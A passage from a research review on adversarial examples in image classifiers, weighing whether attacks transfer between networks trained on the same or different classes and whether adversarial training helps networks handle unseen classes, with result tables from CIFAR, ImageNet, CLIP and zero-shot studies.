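| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of frogs, including pictures that neither network had seen. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that these patterns are not "artifacts of finite-sample overfitting".

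The same idea explains transfer. If the patterns belong to the data, networks trained on different samples will probably learn many of the same ones, and an attack on those patterns will affect all the networks. To test this, the researchers trained five architectures on the set with fixed wrong labels, which they made using a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from this set were fooled more often by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. Five architectures are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the explanation.

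All of this is strong evidence against overfitting to individual images, but much weaker evidence against class overfitting, because the test images belonged to the same ten classes as the training images. A texture that separates frogs from dogs could be useless for describing an unseen class, such as teapots.

### Failures that belong to one network

A published reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, considers whether the new network might have copied the old one through its labels, a process called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one cannot be copying parameters. It could be copying useful features, which is what they hypothesise.

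Nakkiran (2019) raised a more serious difficulty in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. When he repeated the training experiment with these examples, the new network did not learn to classify ordinary images. The examples seem to exploit faults in one network rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and say their results do not rule out other causes of fragility.

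Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary adversarial examples gave 62% accuracy on clean images when the wrong labels were random and 33% when they were fixed. With examples chosen not to transfer, the figures were 11% and 8%, about the same as guessing.

Crawford and colleagues then estimated how common each kind is. For every network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random seeds, and averaged the soft labels of those four. They scored each perturbation by how far it moved this average, relative to the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks also respond as if the class had changed, while a score near 0 means that they hardly respond, so the failure is specific to the attacked network.

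| Largest change per colour value (of 255 levels) | Successful adversarial examples scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

Small perturbations therefore often exploit faults specific to one network, while larger ones almost always affect features that its near-copies share. The transfer rate measured in an experiment can be high or low depending on the perturbation size.

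The two weaknesses also respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation favours parameters whose loss changes little when they shift. In Crawford and colleagues' experiment, it reduced the share of network-specific failures at the smallest perturbation size from 64% to 28%. It left the average L2 perturbation needed to alter the shared features at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

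These results limit what the argument from transfer can explain, because step 3 infers a common cause only for failures that networks share. Failures that they do not share need not come from overfitting to individual images, since Crawford and colleagues' five networks all trained on the same images and still had different faults.

### Confusion between similar classes

Some transfer has a more ordinary explanation. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined which wrong classes networks predict. They started with 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly, and collected 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred between networks.

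In 71% of cases, the target network's new answer was already among its five most likely classes for the unaltered image. The correct class ranked first, so the new answer in these cases was one of the four highest-ranked of the 999 wrong classes. Altered pictures of dogs were assigned to another dog class 85% of the time, but this is less surprising than it sounds because 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong to the canine group.

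Networks can agree on such mistakes because two breeds look alike. An attack then only needs to push an image towards an alternative that was already plausible, so we learn little from it about peculiar features. The remaining 29% are harder to explain this way, as are Ilyas and colleagues' results with randomly chosen wrong classes. Ozbulak and colleagues also note that attacks on ImageNet rarely make a second network give a wrong answer chosen in advance.

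### Accurate, fragile networks that fail differently

Tramèr and colleagues built a case where two fragile classifiers for the same classes are not open to the same attacks, so learning the same classes is not enough to produce transfer. They began with a linear and a quadratic classifier for 3s and 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them.

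The researchers then added a signal to two central pixels. In pictures of 3s, one pixel was positive and the other negative, while in pictures of 7s both had the same sign, so the product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic classifier can use this product, but a linear classifier cannot, since neither pixel is informative alone.

Standard perturbations still fooled the linear classifier, and reversing the sign of the central pixels still fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other classifier. Both were trained on the same classes and images, so the difference must have come from which features each could use.

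Architecture has a similar effect in real networks. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that perturbations made against one ResNet transferred much better to other ResNets than to different architectures.

The pattern also appears in vision-language models, which process images together with text and use a vision encoder to turn each image into features. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) reports that adversarial examples transfer better between models with similar vision encoders and very unevenly between others. This may be because different encoders give high importance to different regions of the same image, as *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found.

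Transfer does not depend on architecture alone, however. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), images altered to fool a CLIP model built on a vision transformer also fooled one built on a ResNet, in 84% of attempts to retrieve text for an image and 85% of attempts to retrieve an image for a text. They succeeded only 32% and 50% of the time on ALBEF, a vision-language model outside the CLIP family. Shared training procedures and data may matter more here than a shared architecture. Transfer rates between two models also differed by direction, so a single rate cannot measure how much the models have in common.

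*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a general account of when transfer fails, which distinguishes changes to the input from changes to a network's internal features. Suppose one network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, and a second has features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and final weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, and any change to an image affects both equally. But adding $\delta$ directly to the features changes the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$, which may be very different. With 2,048 features and a random rotation, the typical effect on the second network is less than 2% of the effect on the first, and is as likely to have the opposite sign as the same sign.

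Experiments with ten ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, matched this prediction. Changes to the pixels transferred well, but changes to internal features mostly did not, even when they damaged the source network just as much.

Gupta and colleagues use the distinction to explain why two earlier studies found almost no transfer of image attacks between vision-language models. Many of these models convert an image into vectors and insert them into a language model, so changing the image resembles changing the language model's internal features. Consistent with this, image attacks did transfer between models whose internal features had a similar geometry.

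### Robust networks and universal features

Adversarial training changes which features networks share. In *Uncovering Universal Features* (2021), Springer and colleagues trained networks to resist only very small perturbations. Adversarial examples made on these slightly robust networks transferred much better than examples made on ordinary ones, even from convolutional networks to transformers, and even when the attack aimed for a specific wrong class. They proposed that slightly robust networks learn "universal" features, which overlap with those of every network trained on the same dataset.

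In 2022, Jones, Springer and colleagues proposed a stronger version of the idea, that robust networks trained for the same task learn similar representations regardless of architecture or random seed. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested this proposal on three datasets with four measures of similarity. On the full ImageNet, representations became more alike as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant trend.

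On ordinary images, robust networks gave the same answer less often as their robustness increased. Their lower accuracy may explain part of this, since networks that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree. But when Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layers of the most robust ImageNet networks with newly trained ones, agreement rose above that of ordinary networks, even though accuracy fell. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the final layer rather than the features.

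Klabunde and colleagues also made images for each network by altering a picture until its features matched those of a picture from another class. Such an image contains mainly the patterns that the network uses. On these images, robust networks became more alike on all three datasets. They appear to rely on similar patterns without having identical representations or giving identical answers.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) connects this similarity to transfer. Robust classifiers with different architectures were sensitive to similar changes, and simple attacks transferred well between them. The similarity was close to zero between two ordinary classifiers, and between an ordinary and a robust one. The last result contrasts with the success of Springer and colleagues' slightly robust networks, perhaps because those networks had much weaker adversarial training.

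If transfer measures class overfitting, the strong transfer between robust networks means that they overfit to their classes more than ordinary networks do. Kotyan and colleagues argue the opposite, that adversarial training helps networks represent unseen classes.

### Class overfitting as the shared cause

The best support for class overfitting comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), who challenged Ilyas and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built some training sets of images with mainly robust features and others with mainly non-robust features, both taken from classifiers trained with labels. They trained networks on each set in four ways, one with labels and three without, and fitted a linear probe to each trained network. They divided each probe's accuracy by the accuracy obtained after the same kind of training on ordinary images.

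On CIFAR-10, robust features retained at least 79% of the usual accuracy under every training method, but non-robust features retained as little as 31%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, non-robust features retained 65% when the network trained with labels and 14% when it trained by removing noise from images. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to shortcuts that work only for a particular training task, which is close to class overfitting.

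There are two reasons for caution. First, the non-robust features came from classifiers trained with labels, so they may have suited that kind of training from the start. Second, adversarial examples transferred poorly between the methods that use no labels, which suggests that each training task produces its own weaknesses, whether or not it involves classes.

Non-robust features can also be meaningful to people. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), Springer and colleagues propose that many of them respond to small parts of recognisable objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker can easily disturb such a feature because the part is small. But a whisker detector would still help to describe a lynx, even if the network had never seen one, so a fragile feature need not be specific to the classes seen in training.

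Transfer also cannot reveal features that a network computes but does not use. Two networks could give identical answers to every image even if the second also computed features for handles and spouts that its final layer ignored. Every adversarial example for one would fool the other, yet a linear probe could learn to recognise teapots only from the second network's features. Networks with the same amount of transfer can therefore represent unseen classes well or badly.

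Transfer shows that many adversarial examples exploit regularities that different networks learn from similar data. To find out whether those regularities depend on the list of classes, researchers need to change the list while keeping the kind of image the same, and test whether adversarial examples still transfer.

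## Do adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different classes?

Adversarial examples can transfer between networks trained on different classes, although they are usually less effective on the second network. An attacker can often make that network give a wrong answer, but can reliably choose which wrong answer only when the two networks' classes are closely related. On balance, the results suggest that adversarial examples exploit fragile features useful for many classes, rather than weaknesses specific to one set of classes.

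Networks trained on different classes provide a better test of how general fragile features are than networks trained for the same task. If a network's fragile features are useful only for separating cats from ships, perturbations that exploit them should have little effect on a network that separates snakes from trucks. If the features describe many kinds of object, the perturbations should still cause errors.

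A fair test needs two comparisons, but few experiments include both. The first is with random noise of the same size, which shows how many errors any change to the image would cause. The second is with the same attack made on a source network that has the same classes as the target, which shows how much less effective the attack becomes when the classes differ.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) gave an early sign that the classes need not match. It reports that images altered to fool ImageNet networks also misled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service with very different labels. The researchers did not know the service's training data, so they could not tell what it shared with their own networks.

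### Aiming for a class the source never learned

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021). They grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones, such as "big cat", which covers cougars, lynxes, snow leopards, jaguars and tigers. They trained the source networks on 15 of the broad classes and the target networks on the other 15, so the two sides used the same kind of photograph but shared no classes or training images. The networks in an earlier study, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020), shared ten of their 15 classes but no training images.

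Inkawhich and colleagues made two such splits. In the easier one, the source and target have related classes. For example, the source has house cats and the target has big cats. In the harder one, the source has all four groups of dogs, and the target has all the cats and road vehicles.

The attacker wants the target network to answer "large vehicle", but the source has no such class. The attack gets around this in four steps:

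1. Show the target network ordinary images from the source's classes and record its answers.
2. Find a source class that the target often labels "large vehicle", such as small vehicles. This class serves as a proxy.
3. Take an image that the target classifies correctly, such as a monkey, and alter it until the source networks respond as if it showed a small vehicle. No colour value may change by more than 16 levels out of 255.
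4. Show the altered image to the target network.

The researchers carried out step 3 with two attacks. One raises the proxy class's probability at the source's output. The other makes the features at several intermediate layers resemble those of the proxy class. They used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together as the source and tested six target architectures. The table gives average results of the intermediate-feature attack for ten of the 21 pairs of classes.

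| Split | Proxy class (source) | Chosen class (target) | Misclassified | Given the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Spaniel | Any dog | 75% | 69% |
| Easier | Small vehicle | Large vehicle | 76% | 65% |
| Easier | Lizard | Snake | 70% | 57% |
| Easier | Insect | Beetle | 68% | 32% |
| Easier | Boat | Large vehicle | 60% | 2% |
| Harder | Train | Large vehicle | 61% | 45% |
| Harder | Insect | Spider | 56% | 44% |
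| Harder | Spaniel | House cat | 60% | 23% |
| Harder | Boat | Large vehicle | 48% | 6% |
| Harder | Fruit | Fungus | 52% | 6% |

Averaged over all the pairs, the target network gave the attacker's chosen answer for 33% of images in the easier split and 21% in the harder one. It gave any wrong answer for 63% and 54%, respectively. Reducing the overlap between the two sets of classes therefore lowered the rate of chosen answers by about a third, but the overall error rate by only about a seventh.

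Inkawhich and colleagues did not report errors under random noise, but their attack on the source network's output is a rough substitute because it limited perturbations to the same size. That attack caused errors on only 24–32% of images and produced the chosen answer on at most 14%, so perturbation size alone cannot explain why the attack on intermediate features succeeded.

The output attack was weak even when both networks had learned the class. In a further experiment, the researchers used ImageNet networks to attack networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place. They tried eight classes that occur in both datasets, such as carousels, and 12 pairs of related classes, such as coral reef and deep ocean. The output attack produced the chosen answer for about 3% of images with shared classes and 2% with related ones. This makes it less likely that the attack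 failed earlier because it exploited class boundaries specific to the source network.

The attack on intermediate features produced the attacker's chosen answer for 44% of images with shared classes and 26% of images with related ones. It caused errors on 89% and 84%, respectively. Sharing a class again affected the attacker's control over the answer much more than the error rate.

Success also depended on the original picture's class. When the chosen class was "snake", the attack succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. Inkawhich and colleagues found no original class that was best for every attack.

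### Orderly answers to unfamiliar classes

The answers recorded in step 1 are also evidence about unseen classes, because the images are unaltered and the target network has never trained on their classes. Inkawhich and colleagues found clear patterns in these answers, whereas a network without useful features for those classes might scatter them. Networks in the easier split mostly matched dogs with dogs, cats with cats and vehicles with vehicles. In the harder split, they often labelled insects and beetles "spider", and trains and boats "large vehicle".

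The patterns were similar in a ResNet-34, a DenseNet-169 and a VGG-19, so they depend mainly on the data rather than the architecture. The researchers suggest that the patterns arise because related animals share visible parts, such as the jointed legs of beetles and spiders, and can also share textures, such as the scales of lizards and snakes.

This supports the premise of Raw Zero-Shot, that networks describe a new class in terms of the classes they know. It is weaker evidence that they describe the new class well, because the record contains only the network's top answer for each image. A network could classify every lizard as a snake because both have scales, yet lack any feature that distinguishes the two.

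Classes with strong matches do not all make good proxies, which suggests that a network's response to an unseen class does not largely determine its fragility. The target networks associated both small vehicles and boats with large vehicles, but small vehicles succeeded as a proxy 65% of the time and boats 2%. Inkawhich and colleagues concluded that a strong match is not sufficient for a successful attack. They believe it is necessary, but tested only pairs with strong matches.

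### Varying shared classes and shared images

In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trained a source network and a target network with the same architecture, each on half of a dataset's classes (50 each for CIFAR-100). They separately varied how many classes the two networks had in common and what share of the training images for those classes both networks received. They kept the amount of training data constant.

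They attacked the source network with projected gradient descent and measured the target network's drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the altered images. The table shows how this drop correlated with each kind of overlap.

| Dataset | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |
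| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |

The number of shared classes correlated strongly with transfer only on the two datasets with ten classes. On the two datasets with 100 classes, it mattered little, and attacks transferred better when the networks had trained on the same images. If fragility came mainly from the list of classes, the correlation should be strongly positive on every dataset. The correlation of −0.31 on CIFAR-100 may be due to chance, because that experiment had only 25 combinations of overlap, and a correlation between 25 points must be stronger than about 0.40 to reach p < 0.05.

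One possible explanation is that class overfitting is worse when there are few classes. A network that separates five classes can rely on features specific to them, whereas one that separates 50 needs more widely useful features. This would agree with experiments by Galanti and colleagues and by Harun and colleagues, in which training on more classes gave better features for new classes. But Richards and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on the datasets with 100 classes and for only 10 or 20 on the others. Longer training could have made the networks fit individual images more closely, which would increase the effect of sharing those images. Richards and colleagues say that the cause is unknown.

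The design has other limits. The perturbations could be as large as 0.3, which is about 77 levels out of 255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Perturbations this large may hide weaknesses specific to one network, which Crawford and colleagues found mostly with small ones. Richards and colleagues also tested only images from classes that both networks were trained on. When the networks shared few classes, results varied widely between repeated runs.

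A modified attack reduced the effect of class overlap. At each step, it averages perturbations computed with many different random subsets of the source network's output classes hidden, so the result cannot depend on any one class. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the attack's success barely changed with the number of shared classes. Perturbations can evidently exploit weaknesses that do not depend on particular source classes.

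Richards and colleagues also applied adversarial training to both networks on Mini-ImageNet. They expected it to protect the target network, but it lowered accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 percentage points. The drop tended to be larger when the networks shared fewer classes (correlation −0.55) and was almost unrelated to the share of images they had in common. The researchers suggest that adversarial training can overfit to the data and classes used for it, which would cast doubt on Kotyan and colleagues' claim that it improves the response to unseen classes.

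Part of the result could simply reflect lower accuracy before the attack. The adversarially trained networks must have started with lower accuracy, because in their figures attacks generally removed fewer points from these networks. The source network could also have contributed, since Springer and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on slightly robust networks transfer better. Applying adversarial training only to the target would rule out this effect of the source.

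### Perturbations learned from unrelated images

Networks trained on photographs may share weaknesses simply because photographs have much in common. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) tested transfer from less similar images. They trained a generator, a network that alters any image it is given, to fool a fixed classifier. Generators trained only on paintings or comics changed the predictions of some ImageNet networks on about 99% of photographs.

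Naseer and colleagues obtained this figure by training the generators against ImageNet classifiers, so the source and target had the same classes, even though the generators' training images were unrelated to the target's. For a source with different classes, they used ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The table compares the two kinds of source by the share of ImageNet photographs on which the target's prediction changed. The generators were trained on paintings and could change each colour value by at most 10 levels.

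| Perturbation | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 24% | 17% |
| Learned against ChexNet | 47% | 29% |
| Learned against an ImageNet ResNet-152 | 86% | 75% |

This experiment compares perturbations learned against ChexNet with both noise and perturbations learned against an ImageNet network, as a fair test requires. The ChexNet perturbations worked better than noise, but their additional effect was only about a fifth to two-fifths that of the ImageNet perturbations. Similar architecture did not make up the difference, since ChexNet is also a DenseNet-121. Most of the additional effect therefore depended on something the ImageNet networks shared. The experiment cannot show whether this was their classes or the kind of images they were trained on, since X-rays also look very different from photographs.

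Naseer and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on two halves of ImageNet with 500 classes each. This setup comes closer to isolating the effect of the classes, but they used it to compare two losses for training the generator.

*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained generators of adversarial examples against ImageNet networks and tested them on classifiers for other datasets. It argued that an attack on the source network's last layer may overfit to the source's task, whereas intermediate layers hold more general features. With a DenseNet-169 as the source, an output attack reduced the average accuracy of nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers from 91% to 62%, and an attack on intermediate features reduced it to 29%. On four datasets with broader classes, however, the two attacks were about equally effective.

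The amount of transfer also varied greatly between datasets. With a VGG-16 as the source, the attack on intermediate features reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74% to 22%, but accuracy on house numbers fell only from 96% to 90%. Accuracy on STL-10 fell only from 78% to 69%, even though it contains everyday animals and vehicles much like ImageNet's.

Pretraining may inflate some of these results. If the bird, car and aircraft classifiers started from pretrained ImageNet networks, they inherited features learned from the source's classes. The same concern applies to ChexNet.

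### One perturbation for many datasets and tasks

CLIP takes its class names as text, so a user can change the classes without retraining it. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used ImageNet pictures and 64 CLIP image encoders to make a single pattern intended to disrupt CLIP models when added to any image. The pattern could change each colour value by at most 12 levels.

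Huang and colleagues then added the pattern to images from eight classification datasets and tested nine other CLIP encoders on them. On average, the pattern removed 76% of the encoders' original accuracy. The loss was 98% on CIFAR-100, 89% on traffic signs and 57% on STL-10. A pattern made with only one encoder removed 48% on average. Changing the dataset used to make the pattern had little effect, so they concluded that the choice of encoders mattered more.

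In this experiment, the list of possible answers changed between datasets but each encoder's features did not. The results show that an encoder's fragility does not depend on which classes a user asks about. They leave open what happens when encoders learn from different classes, because CLIP encoders learn from large, varied collections that cover many of the same objects. Huang and colleagues found that the training data shaped the patterns. For example, encoders trained on aerial and satellite images produced patterns that resembled such images.

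The perturbation also affected models that write captions or answer questions about images, but its effect varied much more. On one standard photo dataset, it lowered the caption score by 64% for BLIP2 but by about 30% for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4.

Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, also found limits to transfer between tasks. They designed perturbations to disrupt the matching of images with text, then applied them to other tasks. Perturbing the images and changing one word of each description reduced accuracy at locating the described objects from 51% to 33%. In captioning, a score for agreement with human captions fell from 131 to 107. They argue that models trained for different tasks learn different features and so have different weaknesses. However, the models and image collections changed along with the tasks,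 so any of these could have weakened the attack.

In examples from *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), one altered image led a model to describe, recognise and locate the wrong object consistently, which the researchers attribute to the model's common representation of objects across these tasks. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* that developers now commonly build systems for classification, depth estimation and image retrieval on the same pretrained network. Transfer between such systems is therefore weak evidence about transfer between networks trained on different classes.

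### Fragile features that serve many classes

Inkawhich and colleagues found that attacks between networks with no common class do considerably more damage than noise, which contradicts the idea that all fragility comes from peculiarities of one class list. Class overfitting could still explain part of the fragility if some fragile features are specific to the classes and others are not. Richards and colleagues' results on datasets with ten classes fit this weaker version, as does the large drop in attack strength between X-rays and photographs, but neither result isolates the effect of the classes.

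A better test would use the same photographs of animals with two different sets of labels. One network might sort them by species and another by whether the animal is indoors or outdoors. If small perturbations transferred between these networks as often as between two networks that both sort by species, that would be strong evidence that the choice of classes doesn't affect transfer.

The successful attacks also suggest, in contrast to what Kotyan and colleagues propose, that a network could be easy to fool partly because of features that generalise well to unseen classes. To push an image towards "snake", the attacker uses features that the source network learned from lizards and other classes, without any labelled snakes. The attack works because the target network uses similar features to recognise snakes. These features are fragile because a small perturbation can imitate them, but they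 also carry information about a class that the source never learned.

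## Does improving one of the two abilities improve the other?

Improving one ability sometimes improves the other. Adversarial training can give a network features that work better on new tasks, mainly when the new images are blurry or there are few of them to learn from. But networks that recognise many classes without being trained specifically on them can still lose nearly all their accuracy to tiny adversarial perturbations.

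Modifying a network is the best available test of whether poor generalisation to unseen classes and adversarial fragility share a cause, because comparisons of existing networks can be misleading. If one bias causes both, a change that reduces the bias should reduce both. The test is imperfect, because an intervention such as adversarial training also changes other things, including accuracy on ordinary images.

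### Adversarial training and new tasks

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained four sizes of ResNet on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training. For the adversarial training, they used nine limits on the L2 size of the perturbations, from 0.01 to 5. They tested each network on 12 other datasets, both with a linear probe on fixed features and by fine-tuning the whole network.

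For each dataset, the researchers compared the best ordinary network with the best adversarially trained one. With fixed features, the adversarially trained network was more accurate on all 12 datasets, by an average of 5.2 percentage points. Most of that gain comes from CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 81% to 96%, and CIFAR-100, where it rose from 60% to 81%. The average gain on the other ten datasets was 2.7 points. With full fine-tuning, the average gain over all 12 was only about 0.8 points.

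These comparisons use the perturbation limit that worked best on each dataset, which was usually small. The table shows results for one architecture, ResNet-50, with fixed features as the limit increased.

| Dataset | No adversarial training | Limit 0.5 | Limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (seen classes) | 75.8% | 73.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 91.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 74.2% | 79.4% |
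| Aircraft | 37.3% | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 47.3% | 40.3% |
| Food | 65.5% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| Flowers | 91.3% | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| Textures | 68.1% | 65.2% | 59.6% |
| Birds | 48.4% | 47.5% | 37.1% |

An L2 size of 3 is equivalent to changing every colour value in these images by about 2 levels out of 255. At that limit, ResNet-50 improved on three of the 12 datasets and got worse on nine.

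The largest gains are also the weakest evidence about unseen classes. ImageNet already contains many kinds of dog, ship and truck, so most of CIFAR-10's classes are not new to an ImageNet network. The image quality is new, though, because CIFAR-10's pictures are 32 pixels wide and look blurred when enlarged to ImageNet's size.

Salman and colleagues tested the effect of image quality by shrinking the images in all 12 datasets to 32 pixels and enlarging them again. The ResNet-50 trained adversarially with a perturbation limit of 3 then beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on every dataset. On the food dataset, for example, it was 6.6 points behind on sharp images but 10 points ahead on blurred ones. The classes were the same in both tests, so their novelty cannot explain the reversal.

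They suggest that the best limit depends on how fine the differences between classes are. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes to an image, so if two species of bird differ only by such a change, the network loses the information that separates them. Blurring removes fine detail anyway, leaving the coarse patterns that adversarially trained networks use well.

Some of the gains on sharp pictures may not come from robustness. On birds, food, scenes and Caltech-256 (everyday objects), the widest network gave the best results, with a limit of 0.01 or 0.03. A limit of 0.01 allows an average change of less than a hundredth of one brightness level, yet it raised the widest network's accuracy on food from 65.0% to 69.3% and hardly changed its ImageNet accuracy. For the other three architectures, adversarial training raised the best result on these four datasets by less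 than one point or not at all.

Salman and colleagues conclude that extra width helps adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones. But the changes to the inputs were so small that training against them can hardly have made the networks robust, so some other difference between the training runs may explain the extra benefit.

Robustness may still have a real benefit that lower accuracy partly hides. When the researchers fixed the limit at 3 and compared six other architectures, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on new datasets. They propose that robustness and accuracy each help feature transfer, but that adversarial training increases robustness while reducing accuracy. If they are right, a method that made networks robust without reducing their accuracy would improve transfer more consistently.

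### Few images and unfamiliar datasets

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, focused on how much training data is available for the new task. They took four ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, one ordinary and three adversarially trained, and fine-tuned them on six datasets. They varied the number of images and how many layers they updated, producing 14,400 fine-tuned networks.

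The main comparison used an adversarially trained network with an L2 limit of 3 and updated the last three blocks of layers. This network learned faster than the ordinary one and beat it on all six datasets, especially when there were few images to learn from.

The gains were largest on house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, the two datasets least like ImageNet. These are better examples of unseen classes than CIFAR-10 because ImageNet has no classes for digits or Japanese characters, so the gains on them are some of the best support for the proposed link. But both datasets contain very small images, so blur could again explain part of the gains.

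Utrera and colleagues attribute the benefit to adversarially trained networks relying more on shapes than on textures. They tested ImageNet networks on photographs redrawn in the style of paintings, which keeps the shapes but replaces the textures. The adversarially trained network classified 20% correctly and the ordinary one 11%. After fine-tuning on such pictures, the figures were 64% and 36%. The adversarially trained network also did better on photographs of objects after the researchers lowered the resolution or filtered out fine detail.

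A preference for shapes can help a network with a new class, but this doesn't show that ordinary networks are fragile because they overfit to the classes they were trained on. A fragile texture may also describe unseen classes. Salman and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks did better on new datasets than networks trained to ignore texture, so the preference for shapes is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

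Not every experiment found a benefit. Utrera and colleagues discuss work by Shafahi and colleagues in which a network adversarially trained on ImageNet did worse than an ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. That network was trained with an L-infinity limit of 5 levels, and Utrera and colleagues respond that an L2 limit gives better results. But the type of limit cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Salman and colleagues obtained gains on both datasets with L-infinity limits of 4 and 8 levels.

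Both groups measured how well a network learns a new task from labelled images. Kotyan and colleagues found that adversarial training usually makes soft labels for an unseen class more consistent. This also suggests that adversarial training helps with unseen classes, although lower confidence could explain the result. Salman and colleagues also cite Aggarwal and colleagues, who found that adversarially trained networks did better at zero-shot learning.

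### CLIP recognises many classes but is fragile

The reverse test starts with networks that are unusually good at recognising classes without labelled examples, of which CLIP is the best known. If this ability and robustness had the same source, CLIP should be harder to fool than an ordinary classifier.

CLIP is extremely fragile to adversarial attacks. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 14 datasets without training it on any of them. Its average accuracy was 62% on unaltered images but 0.05% when AutoAttack could change each colour value by at most one level out of 255.

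*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more vulnerable than standard networks to common attacks on CIFAR-10. CLIP was also much easier to fool with misleading words added to a picture, because it can read text. Broader training can therefore add new vulnerabilities along with new abilities.

CLIP shows that a network can recognise a wide range of classes and still be fragile. But many of these classes probably appeared in its training data, so a test of unseen classes needs a stricter separation between training and test classes.

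### Attacks on attribute-based classifiers

Attribute-based zero-shot learning provides that separation. It predicts an image's attributes and chooses the class that best matches them. *A Deep Dive into Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu, 2020) studies attacks on the class predictions of such systems.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested three recent methods, each with a different kind of network, on datasets of 50 animal classes (10 unseen), 200 bird classes (50 unseen) and 717 scene classes (72 unseen).

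When only unseen classes were possible answers, the three methods classified 63–79% of unaltered images correctly. A five-step projected gradient descent attack reduced the accuracy of all three to 0.1% or less. The methods had learned attributes well enough to recognise new classes, but this did not protect them from the attack.

The results were harder to interpret when the possible answers also included the seen classes. Zero-shot classifiers tend to favour seen classes, so researchers subtract a penalty $\gamma$ from the score of every seen class:

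$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \big[\cos(\tilde s, s_y) - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}(y \text{ is seen})\big]$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the list of attributes the network predicts for the image, $s_y$ is the list that defines class $y$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one.

Suppose horses are a seen class, zebras are an unseen class and the penalty is 0.10. A picture of a horse scores 0.90 for "horse" and 0.60 for "zebra", so the classifier correctly chooses "horse". An attack changes the scores to 0.70 and 0.65. The penalty then lowers the "horse" score to 0.60, and the classifier chooses "zebra". With a penalty of 0.02, "horse" would score 0.68 and the classifier would still choose correctly.

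Peng and colleagues found this effect on a large scale. The table gives the results on the animal dataset for PSVMA, the vision-transformer method.

| Attack | Penalty | Accuracy, unseen classes | Accuracy, seen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 69.9% | 84.4% |
| Standard, 5 steps | 2.8 | 35.4% | 0.0% |
| Standard, 5 steps | 0.2 | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Bias attack, 5 steps | 0.7 | 14.1% | 6.3% |
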